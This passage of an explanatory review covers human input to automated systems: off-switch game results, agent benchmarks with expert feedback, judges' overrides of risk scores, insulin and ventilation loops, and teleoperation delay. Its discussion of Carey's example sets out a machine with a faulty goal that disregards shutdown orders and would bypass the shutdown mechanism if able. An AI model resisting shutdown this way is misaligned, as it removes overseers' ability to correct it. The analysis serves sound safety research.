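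The argument fails if the robot's model leaves out something that people care about. Suppose the warehouse arm's model of a good pick covers only speed and breakage. A worker tells it to leave an easy, sturdy box where it is, because the manufacturer has just recalled that batch. No preference about speed or breakage could explain this order, so the arm treats it as a mistake and picks the box. The worker has exactly the kind of knowledge that makes a person worth consulting, but the arm disregards it because its model doesn't account for recalls.

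In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed more than it should have, and could perform worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include more features in the model rather than fewer.

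They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action. A robot with a complete model nearly always would. If the robot often would not, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. With this test, the robot did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. The test assumes a simplified account of how people make mistakes, and the simulated human was built to follow that account.

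*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a worse fault, a programming error in the goal itself. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe option is worth 1 to the human. A risky option is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and the machine does not know which group its user is in. One machine in ten has a sign error that replaces the −50 with +54.

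The faulty machine estimates that everyone gains more from the risky option than from the safe one, so it takes the risky option whatever the human orders. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which alone lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative however well the human gives orders. A shutdown command does not help, because the machine weighs it against the faulty estimate and carries on. In terms of the ask-or-act threshold, the machine has *p* = 1, and no value of *r* is high enough.

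Carey then supposes that designers build the machine to stop when it receives a shutdown order, regardless of its estimate. The human can now order the safe option and follow up with a shutdown order. Sound machines take the safe option and earn 1, while faulty ones head for the risky option but stop and earn 0, so the average is 0.9. This works only if the machine cannot bypass the point where the order takes effect, because a faulty machine will do so if it can.

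Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown does not solve the problem either. A large reward makes machines that are working properly shut down too. A reward that exactly offsets what the machine loses by shutting down fails as soon as avoiding the switch brings a small separate benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named wrong models as a subject for later work, so Carey's example limits their result more than it refutes it. Still, it means the result is weakest when the designers have made a mistake they do not know about, which is when people most want an off switch. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two reasons why a machine might not defer. The machine might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

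### When both sides know something

In the original game the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Their example is a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has checked the deletion code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The person does not know this. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

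| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. The average payoff depends on who decides and what they have been told:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Assistant decides alone | 0.50 |
| Assistant always asks, without describing the code | 1.00 |
| Assistant runs legacy code and asks only about modern code | 1.75 |
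| Assistant describes the code and the person decides | 2.00 |

A bare request for permission works poorly because the person doesn't know what they are approving. On version 1.0, they should refuse, since a crash would do more harm than a successful deletion would do good, but refusing also blocks the legacy code that would have worked. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do if they cannot share what they know. So always asking can be the wrong policy even when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant wants only what the human wants.

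In the last row, one sentence from the assistant about the code brings the average to 2, the highest possible. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. An approval screen that shows only "run this command?" therefore wastes much of what the person knows.

In the cases in between, more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can mean that the machine should ask less often, even when the extra information goes to the human. The number of questions a machine asks is therefore a poor measure of how well people and machine are working together. Garber and colleagues assume that asking is free, that there is only one round and that the human makes no errors, all of which favour asking.

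### Agents doing paid work

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 322 real freelance jobs, such as translations, spreadsheets and engineering drawings, from the online marketplace Upwork. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 requirements for each job, and a submission passed only if it met every requirement marked critical or important. When an agent failed, an expert judged whether it had met each requirement and wrote comments, and the agent tried again.

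| Agent's model | Passed on first attempt | Passed after feedback | Gain (percentage points) | Share of retried failures that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 19.0% |

Human feedback may not account for all of the gains, because the comparison is between a first attempt and a second. Agents do not produce the same work every time, and some failed jobs would have passed on a second attempt without comments. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include a control in which agents tried again without feedback.

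A retry alone could explain anything from none of the gain to all of it. If an agent had the same 20% chance of completing every job, a second attempt without feedback would rescue 20% of the failures, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rescued *with* feedback. If instead every job were either within the agent's ability or beyond it, a retry would rescue nothing, and the whole gain would come from the expert.

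The gain probably comes partly from the person's comments and partly from the second attempt itself. If an agent always passed 12 of 100 jobs, never passed 72, and had an even chance on each of the other 16, it would pass about 20 on the first attempt. Retrying the 80 failures without comments would rescue about 4, a third of the observed gain. This split is invented, and the published results don't show how close it is to the real one. Running each failed job a second time without comments would show that.

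Even a blind retry needs someone to notice that the first attempt failed. In UpBench, the expert did this, so part of the expert's contribution was identifying failures rather than giving advice. An agent working alone would have to detect its own failures or redo every job, including the ones it had got right.

The jobs also gave the experts little chance to use private knowledge. Each had a fixed price and a single deliverable, and experts checked that the post included everything needed to do the work without substantial follow-up questions. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out jobs where the client wants something they haven't written down. Feedback may help more on those jobs.

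Yi and colleagues compare methods by multiplying the chance of success by the value of the job, then subtracting the cost. With a gain of 12 percentage points in the chance of success and a hypothetical $6 for the expert's time, feedback pays for itself only on jobs worth more than $50. If half the gain came from the retry rather than the feedback, that threshold would be $100.

The three models date from 2025, and newer ones pass more on their own. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 388 office tasks spread over some 20,000 files. The best agent scored about 60%, and a person with tools scored 80.7%. By September 2026, *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by the developers of the language model of that name, listed 65.8% for Claude Opus 5, the highest score among the seven models it compared. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the gap has narrowed to about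 15 points. Many of the tasks depend on unwritten office conventions and on which version of a file is current, which a worker would normally know. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the person's lead comes from that knowledge and how much from general skill.

### What the help consists of

*Atria Dawn* also describes how its developers worked with AI agents while they built the model, and it has unusually detailed figures on what people contributed. Participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each task. Out of 588 tasks with an answer, the agent recovered by itself in 23.0%, a person helped in 76.0%, and 1.0% stayed unresolved. The help took these forms, as shares of all 588 tasks:

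- The person added context or clarified the requirements in 35.2%.
- They diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%.
- They edited part of the work themselves in 3.2%.
- They took the work over in 0.7%.

Coordinating resources made up most of the small remainder. Nearly half of the help was telling the agent something it did not know, and a person almost never had to finish the job. Similarly, when an agent's main output needed substantial changes, the agent made them itself after feedback in 75.4% of cases, and a person edited the output directly in 19.2%.

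Memory probably distorts these figures. People are more likely to remember a difficulty they had to sort out than one the agent fixed quietly, and participants were asked for the *most* consequential one. Both would inflate the 76%. The split between kinds of help seems less affected, although someone who spent an hour editing might later remember it as "clarifying". The participants were also developing an AI model and had an interest in how capable agents look. It is unclear from the records whether the agent asked for help or the person stepped in.

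The report also cites OpenAI's finding that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't show how many of those interventions were needed. As with UpBench, some of the tasks might have succeeded without them.

People at Atria Dawn had to repeat much the same diagnoses in later tasks. An agent's lessons from a failed run stayed in that session or its records, while the researcher carried them into the next task. Telling an agent something once therefore does not end the person's advantage in knowledge, as it would with a colleague who remembers it.

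### Merchants and judges who override

The people helping the agents mostly responded when a machine was stuck. Merchants and judges often have to decide whether they know enough to overrule a recommendation the machine has already made.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override software that recommended which parts to stock. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%, but they raised it for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

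Private information plausibly explains the pattern. A growing product has a short sales history, so the software has little data, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out. For a mature product, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows. Changing conditions explain the pattern less well, because demand for a declining product is also changing, and merchants made results worse for those products. A decline probably differs because it shows up in the sales figures, where the software can detect it, so a person's sense of change seems to help only before the change appears in the data.

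Bail judges in the United States often see a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and they may override the algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures whether these overrides improve decisions. Because nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, the paper develops quasi-experimental methods to make the comparison. It finds that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

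A judge who overrides at random reverses right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so *h* and *f* in the review formula are equal. If both kinds of error are equally bad, such overrides help only when the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. A few judges do make useful overrides, but averages across judges hide this. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to striking events.

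Private information seems to matter in both studies, but access to it is not enough. Every judge had access to facts about the defendant that the score left out, and most did not improve on the score. A retailer could act on its result with a simple rule that allows overrides on new products only. A court has no such rule available, since it would first have to find out which of its judges belong to the 10% who improve on the score.

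## Medical control loops: insulin, anaesthesia and ventilation

A judge who overrides a risk score acts after the algorithm, whereas a person with type 1 diabetes who enters a meal into an insulin pump does so before the pump acts. Researchers have run randomised trials of pumps with and without meal entries, several of them in the same patients, so they can measure what the person's input adds. Hospitals have also run large trials of automatic oxygen, ventilation and anaesthesia. Most of those compare adjustments made by a computer with adjustments made by a clinician, which is a different comparison because clinicians remain in charge either way.

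### How an insulin loop works

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. Automated insulin delivery systems use a sensor to measure glucose under the skin every few minutes, an algorithm to calculate a dose, and a pump to infuse insulin through a thin tube.

*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto et al., 2026) describes two common insulin-dosing algorithms. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G uses one that adds up how far glucose is from the target now, how far it has been over time, and how fast it is changing. Tandem's t:slim X2 uses one that predicts glucose up to half an hour ahead with a model of the body, and bases the dose on that prediction.

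Both have to work with a slow drug. A healthy pancreas releases insulin straight into the bloodstream within minutes of a meal. Pumped insulin has to be absorbed from the tissue under the skin, so the usual rapid-acting types take about an hour or more to reach full effect and keep working for several hours, while bread and jam start to raise glucose within about 15 minutes. If the pump gives too much insulin, it can only stop the background supply and wait, and the person may have to eat sugar to avoid hypoglycaemia, a low glucose level that causes shakiness, confusion and sometimes seizures.

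Most current systems are hybrid closed loops. The algorithm controls the background dose and makes corrections, while the user announces each meal, usually by entering grams of carbohydrate, so the pump can give a large dose, or bolus, at the start.

Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) report in *Fully closed-loop systems* that some people use the term "fully closed loop" for any insulin system that needs no meal announcements, and others only for one that needs no input at all. Under the first definition, users may still have to tell the system about exercise. The CamAPS HX system in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* needs no announcements but has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions, which leave the user on the loop.

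Few people have used fully closed-loop insulin systems outside trials. DISN UK's *World's first commercially available fully closed loop algorithm* describes the approval of a CamDiab product, with a pilot planned for early 2026. In *Diabetes Dialogue*, Isaacs (October 2026) still described automated insulin delivery as reliant on users announcing meals and exercise.

### Feedforward and feedback

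Feedback control reacts to a measured error, while feedforward control acts on advance warning of a disturbance. A meal is a disturbance that a glucose sensor cannot detect until glucose is already rising.

A rough estimate shows what the warning is worth. Suppose a meal starts to raise glucose *a* minutes after the first bite, at a rate *v*. The pump gives the meal dose *d* minutes after the first bite, and the insulin takes *i* minutes to start working. Before any insulin opposes it, glucose rises by

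*v* × (*d* + *i* − *a*)

The table uses invented but plausible values: *v* = 2 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) per minute, *a* = 10, and *i* = 20 except in the last row.

| When the pump gives the meal dose | *d* | Unopposed rise |
|---|---|---|
| User announces the meal 10 minutes before eating | −10 | 0 mg/dL |
| User announces it at the first bite | 0 | 20 mg/dL |
| No announcement, algorithm responds after 35 minutes | 35 | 90 mg/dL |
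| The same, with insulin that starts working in 10 minutes | 35 | 70 mg/dL |

Real insulin starts working gradually, so the figures are only a guide, but they show that faster insulin and advance warning shorten different delays. Only the user can make *d* zero or negative, because an algorithm cannot respond to a meal before it changes a measurement.

Most of the meal-detection algorithms in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, took 20 to 45 minutes to detect a meal. Algorithms can detect meals faster by reacting to smaller rises in glucose, but this produces more false alarms, which can lead to insulin for a meal that nobody ate. Having the patient announce meals avoids this trade-off. One algorithm tested in people detected 83% of meals, after about 26 minutes on average, and raised about one false alarm a day.

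Meal announcements can also be wrong. A hypothetical user needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL. For a 60-gram meal, the right dose is 6 units. If they enter 78 grams, they get 1.8 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 72 mg/dL. If they enter 30 grams, they get 3 units too few, and glucose ends up 120 mg/dL too high.

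Feedback lets the algorithm correct the shortfall by adding insulin, but it can correct the excess only by withholding the background supply, which takes nearly two hours at a typical 1 unit an hour. *Performance of an automated insulin-glucagon delivery system versus automated insulin delivery system* (2026) tested a way around this limit in 13 people, using a pump that could also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The researchers gave meal doses at 50%, 100% and 130% of the right size and added unannounced exercise. Glucose control was similar with and without glucagon, but participants with glucagon needed less rescue sugar and spent more time in the target glucose range after exercise.

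### Trials with and without the announcement

The usual measure is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In the study by Lo Presti and colleagues, 20 adolescents ate the same breakfasts, each with about 30 grams of carbohydrate, six times with a meal announcement and six times without. The order of the two phases was random.

| Average result | Announced | Unannounced |
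|---|---|---|
| Rise after two hours | 31 mg/dL | 72 mg/dL |
| Peak | 182 mg/dL | 226 mg/dL |
| Time in range over four hours | 83% | 67% |
| Time below range over four hours | 2.5% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract reverses the direction of the two-hour result, but its detailed figures are consistent.) By four hours, glucose was back near its starting level whether or not the meal was announced, so feedback did correct the disturbance, but late. Announced meals led to slightly more low glucose, about six minutes in four hours compared with one minute, because a dose given in advance can turn out too large.

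The algorithm also made a difference. In the two hours after unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose by 56 mg/dL in Medtronic users and 87 mg/dL in Tandem users. The adolescents kept their own pumps and the two makes used different sensors, so other differences between users or devices may explain part of this gap.

These were small, standardised breakfasts. The largest trial in daily life found a much smaller effect. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports the CLOSE IT trial, in which 73 adults used an open-source system. They announced meals for 12 weeks and were then randomly assigned to continue or stop for another 12 weeks. Time in range at the end was 69% for those who continued and 66% for those who stopped. After adjustment for starting values, it was 2.2 points lower without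 announcements (95% confidence interval 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher).

The two results seem to conflict. In the breakfast study, each missed announcement reduced time in range by about 39 minutes. Three a day would reduce it by nearly two hours, or 8 percentage points, which is outside the interval in CLOSE IT. The difference in algorithms probably explains some of this. The open-source system can give frequent small boluses when glucose rises unexpectedly, a feature that Lal and colleagues say was developed for unannounced meals. People in daily life also announce meals late, forget them or misjudge the carbohydrate, so an ordinary announcement probably helps less than a correct one before a weighed breakfast. CLOSE IT excluded low-carbohydrate dieters, so its result does not come from people who had little to announce.

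Shorter trials mostly support the same conclusion. Lal and colleagues also describe a study of 16 adolescents at a residential camp, who spent three days each announcing exact carbohydrate counts, announcing rough meal sizes and making no announcements. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three periods, but the study was too small to detect modest differences. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery not yet a match for precise carb counting* (McDermid, 2021) reports an older trial in which time in range over 24 hours was 74.3% with a fully closed loop and 78.1% with a hybrid system. The researchers could not show that the fully closed loop was non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a margin set in advance, even with the help of a second drug, pramlintide, which slows digestion.

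Larger meals are harder for feedback control to handle. In simulations in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, an unannounced 90-gram meal cut time in range from 77.6% to 63.8%, and glucose peaked at 324 mg/dL. Time below range also rose, from 3.8% to 6.9%, probably because insulin the controller gave late was still working after the body had absorbed the meal. The adolescents with small breakfasts, by contrast, had less low glucose without the announcement.

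Faster insulin may help with part of the problem. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 18 adults ate a standard lunch in hospital without a bolus, once with each type of insulin. Over eight hours, time in range was 49% with the faster type and 40% with the standard one, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072). Both figures are low because the period was short and included the missed bolus.

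#### How exact the announcement must be

If the timing of the warning matters most, a rough announcement should keep most of the benefit. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* tested this in a crossover trial with 46 people aged 12 to 20 and found that a simplified announcement was non-inferior to counting grams. Lal and colleagues describe another trial, in which adults who announced every meal as 50 grams spent 79% of the time in range, compared with 73% on conventional therapy without automation. This trial is less informative about announcements because the gain could come from the automation alone.

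Other encouraging results have the same problem. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes 26 adults on dialysis who spent 53% of the time in range with a fully closed loop and 38% with conventional insulin therapy. This is good evidence for automation, but it doesn't show whether the patients would have done better by announcing their meals. A small trial of Medtronic's new MiniMed Vivera algorithm did include phases with and without required meal announcements, and Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, calls the results a sign that the algorithm may hold glucose targets without them. But the 24 adults went through the phases one after another without randomisation, so changes over time could have affected the comparison.

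More direct evidence may come from a 12-month Dutch trial of a fully closed loop that delivers insulin and glucagon, which CenterWatch's *Dual Hormone Closed Loop in Type 1 Diabetes* lists as completed. The trial compares the loop with the most widely used care and with the most advanced technology available.

Hybrid systems also depend on users continuing to announce meals. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* followed young users of a hybrid system for four years after diagnosis. Meal boluses fell by one to two a day as time in range fell. Fewer boluses probably contributed to the decline, but the body's remaining insulin production also fades over the same period, which would lower time in range even in someone who announced every meal.

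A fully closed loop may therefore suit many people even if its control is slightly worse. All these trials measure glucose, not complications such as blindness and kidney failure, which take years to develop. Users notice at once, however, that they no longer have to count carbohydrates. Whether that is worth losing 2 percentage points of time in range, about half an hour a day, is up to the user.

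### Oxygen, ventilation and blood pressure

In hospitals, staff usually control treatment by reading a monitor and turning a dial, and an automatic controller does the same more often. In the SAVE-O2 AI trial, summarised by Critical Care Reviews, 300 hospital patients received extra oxygen through a mask or nasal tube. In one group, a device adjusted the flow continuously, using oxygen saturation readings from a clip. In the other, staff adjusted it, typically checking every one or two hours in intensive care and every four to eight hours on ordinary wards. The device's main advantage is that it checks continuously rather than at intervals.

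*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results of ACTiVE, a trial of automatic ventilation with 1,201 adults in intensive care. The automatic ventilator adjusted breathing rate, breath size, pressure and oxygen in response to the patient's oxygen saturation and exhaled carbon dioxide. Clinicians chose its settings for each patient's condition and could override it at any time (The Bottom Line, *ACTiVE*). The control group also received careful treatment under a protocol, from clinicians interested in ventilation research.

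In the table, the first figure is for automatic control and the second for manual control.

| Loop | How well it held the variable | How patients fared |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen flow (Critical Care Reviews) | In the target range 85% v 63% of the time | Respiratory failure 9% v 7%, deaths 2.6% v 3.4% |
| Ventilation (The Bottom Line) | In a "critical" zone 27% v 45%, with data from only 13% of patients | Median days alive and off the ventilator, out of 28: 16.7 v 16.3. Deaths by day 28: 37.2% v 36.5% |

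Neither trial showed a difference in patient outcomes. SAVE-O2 AI had nine deaths, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm. ACTiVE gives stronger evidence because it was large enough to detect a gain of about 1.5 ventilator-free days. Its result makes a large benefit over good manual care unlikely, although automation might help more in hospitals with fewer skilled staff.

The same pattern appears with drugs that raise blood pressure. The meta-analysis *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* found that automatic systems kept blood pressure in range for longer during surgery than manual control did. It found no significant difference in adverse events or time in intensive care, though it included few patients.

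Better control of a variable may not help the patient if manual control already avoids the dangerous values. In SAVE-O2 AI, most of the gain came from reducing mild oxygen excess, from 29% of the time to 9%. Time with too little oxygen fell only from 3.6% to 2.0%. The gain was 28 percentage points by the device's own sensor but 14 by the hospital's separate monitor, so half of it may reflect evaluating the loop with the same sensor that guides it.

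Automation can reduce clinicians' workload even when patients do equally well without it. In *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation*, a 2013 trial of 24 patients with severe lung injury, clinicians made a median of 2 manual adjustments in 48 hours with the automatic ventilator and 17 with the conventional one. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* cites a review of 51 randomised trials, which also found that automation reduced workload and made adjustments about as well as expert clinicians.

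### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists commonly judge the depth of sleep with the bispectral index, a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from brain activity. The usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. An automatic loop adjusts the dose of propofol, the drug that keeps the patient asleep, to keep the index in that range.

Several trials favour closed-loop control on this measure. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* cites a multicentre trial of 242 patients in which automatic control kept the index within 10 points of its target for considerably longer than manual control. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* describes a similar result in 42 older children. In 40 other children having heart surgery, the closed-loop system and the anaesthetists controlled the index about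 equally well, but the system used less propofol.

*Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports an apparent exception. In burn surgery, the bispectral index was on target for 37% of the time with the automatic system and 43% with standard practice, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is weak evidence against closed-loop anaesthesia because the system adjusted remifentanil, a painkiller, using a separate measure of the body's response to pain, while the bispectral index mostly reflects the sleep drug. The result shows that automating one drug does not necessarily help control a variable that depends more on another.

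### Why the person's input matters more for insulin

The formula for the unopposed rise also suggests why advance warning helps less with ventilation than with insulin. When a ventilated patient's condition changes, carbon dioxide in the breath shows it within a few breaths and oxygen saturation usually within a minute or two. The machine can adjust the next breath and undo that adjustment just as quickly. The delays in sensing and acting are both short compared with the time most patients take to deteriorate, so a warning adds little. With insulin, food raises glucose before the sensor shows it, and the drug works slowly.

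Clinicians still give the ventilator information that it cannot measure. In ACTiVE, they chose different carbon dioxide and oxygen targets for patients with brain injuries and those with chronic lung disease. As in the case of the two blue mugs, the machine cannot determine which goal is right. The clinician can supply this information once and change it when the diagnosis changes, whereas a person with diabetes has to announce every meal.

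Anaesthesia should fall between the two. The surgeon's first cut is a sudden disturbance, but anaesthetists can see it coming and often deepen the anaesthetic or give more painkiller beforehand. Intravenous drugs act within minutes, so a late response does less harm than a late insulin dose for a meal. If this is right, a loop given advance notice of the cut should do better than one that only reacts to it, but by less than an insulin pump gains from a meal announcement. The trials above do not test this because they compare the loop with manual control.

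CLOSE IT is the strongest evidence against giving meal announcements much weight in insulin delivery. It shows that a responsive algorithm can largely make up for their absence over a whole day, at least in adults used to the system. One simulation in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* favoured the announcement-free algorithm, with 96.6% time in range against 91.3% for the hybrid one. Three other simulations favoured the hybrid system by 7 to 14 percentage points, and simulated patients are more predictable than real ones. Announcements still help, but how much depends on the size of the meal, the algorithm and how reliable the person is.

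Some ventilation trials also seem to contradict the result of ACTiVE. *Comparison Between Synchronized Intermittent Mandatory Ventilation (SIMV) and Adaptive Support Ventilation (ASV)* cites earlier studies in which automated modes shortened ventilation. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* reports that a computer-run protocol for weaning children off the ventilator shortened ventilation by more than a day, without a significant difference in deaths or length of stay. But a protocol in which staff checked every day whether the child could breathe alone also saved more than a day. This suggests that the benefit came from regular checks, whether by staff or computer. In ACTiVE, staff checked at least three times a day whether patients in both groups could have the breathing tube removed, which left less for automation to improve.

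Closed-loop ventilation is harder when patients breathe for themselves. *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients* describes a crossover trial in which closed-loop ventilation reduced the mechanical energy delivered to the lungs in passive patients, but not in the group as a whole. This may be because a patient's own effort disturbs the control loop, and the ventilator measures that effort less completely than it measures carbon dioxide or oxygen.

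Measurements can also be wrong. In SAVE-O2 AI, a poor signal from the clip on a sleeping patient led the device to raise the oxygen flow to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. The device responded correctly to the reading it received. A nurse at the bedside could have seen that the patient was comfortable, compared the reading with the second monitor and turned the flow down.

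## Reaction time, delay and shared control

A late insulin dose leaves glucose too high for a while, but the algorithm brings it back down. In a faster loop, such as steering a car or guiding a robot arm, a late correction can make the error worse, because the error may have changed direction by the time the correction arrives. People always respond with some delay, which limits how fast a loop they can control.

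### Why delay destabilises a loop

When an operator uses a joystick that sets a robot arm's speed to keep the arm on a line, the operator pushes harder to bring it back the further it strays. People with practice do this so regularly that a simple formula describes it. This formula, the engineer Duane McRuer's crossover model, treats the person and the machine as one unit. Jackson's *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* describes the unit as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. The gain is how strongly the unit responds to an error. The integration means that the response sets a speed, and the position builds up from it. According to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the delay τ includes lags in the person's nerves and muscles and in transmission.

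The gain ω, in radians per second, sets how fast the operator corrects an error. If ω = 3 and the arm is 1 cm off the line, the operator moves it back at 3 cm a second at first and slows down as the error shrinks.

Now imagine that the arm swings from side to side. A correction that lags half a cycle (180°) behind the error pushes the arm further out instead of back. Even without any delay, the correction lags by a quarter of a cycle (90°), because the joystick sets the speed and the position takes time to follow. The delay adds ω × τ radians, or 57.3° × ω × τ. The angle that remains before the total lag reaches 180° is the phase margin:

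phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω × τ

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a high gain corrects errors quickly, but the gain has to fall below 1 before the lag reaches 180°, or the oscillations grow.

The table applies the model to an arm that is a fixed distance off the line when the operator starts to move it back.

| Delay | Speed of correction (ω) | Phase margin | Time to first reach the line | Overshoot, as a share of the starting error |
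|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3 | 56° | 0.4 s | 12% |
| 0.5 s | 3 | 4° | 0.3 s | 100% |
| 0.5 s | 1.2 | 56° | 1.0 s | 12% |
| 3.5 s | 0.17 | 56° | 6.7 s | 12% |

In the second row, the operator pushes at full strength for half a second because they are still responding to the old error. By then the arm is half a centimetre past the line and still moving, and it reaches 1 cm past the line, as far away as it started. Each later swing is only about 6% smaller than the one before. If the delay were longer than about 0.52 seconds, the swings would grow.

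An operator with a delay of 0.5 seconds has to correct 2.5 times more slowly to get back the first row's margin. A computer with a delay of 0.05 seconds could correct at 12 radians per second with the same margin, four times as fast as a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking* adds that, unlike an automatic controller, a person has a varying delay and trades accuracy against mental effort.

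### Moving and waiting

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators of a delayed remote arm spontaneously made a movement, stopped, and waited to see the result before making the next one. This avoids instability because the operator never corrects an error while an earlier correction is still on its way. In theory, an operator with a delay of 3.5 seconds could instead steer very gently, as in the last row.

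Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested three people on a remote arm whose video picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Black estimated the round-trip delay to the Moon by relay satellite at five to six seconds. The participants stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time rose linearly with the number of times they had to wait for the picture, as Ferrell had found with a simpler arm. If each wait adds 3.5 seconds, a task that takes 20 seconds without delay and needs six waits would take about 41 seconds.

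The delay slowed the work most when the task needed precision. Moving an object across the table takes one long movement, but placing a half-inch peg in a hole an eighth of an inch wider takes several small ones, with a wait after each. In Black's tests, final positioning therefore took a larger share of the total time when there was a delay.

Operators working under delay seem to wait unless something stops them. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* had to impose a pace and a time limit to suppress this habit in a path-following test with delays of up to 2.5 seconds.

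Better controllers can reduce the problem. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* (Hulin, Panzirsch and colleagues, 2021), an overview of work at the German Aerospace Center, describes a method that keeps force feedback stable at delays of up to 3 seconds. With it, operators can plug in a part or pick up and place an object, though the paper still finds such work demanding. The alternative is the supervisory control that Sheridan and Verplank recommended for undersea vehicles, in which the remote robot makes the fine adjustments.

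### How quickly people take over

A driver who takes over from an automated car reacts more slowly than one who is already steering, because they first have to look up, work out what is happening and find the controls. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first steering or braking input. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found averages of around three seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

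A car at 100 km/h travels about 83 metres in three seconds, and many drivers need longer than that to take back control. In a simulator study of takeovers without time pressure, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds among 26 drivers. At that speed, the slowest would have travelled about 700 metres. A system that needs the driver within three seconds will fail with some drivers, even if the average driver is quick enough.

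Drivers can also take back the wheel quickly but steer unsteadily for some time afterward. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after a handover.

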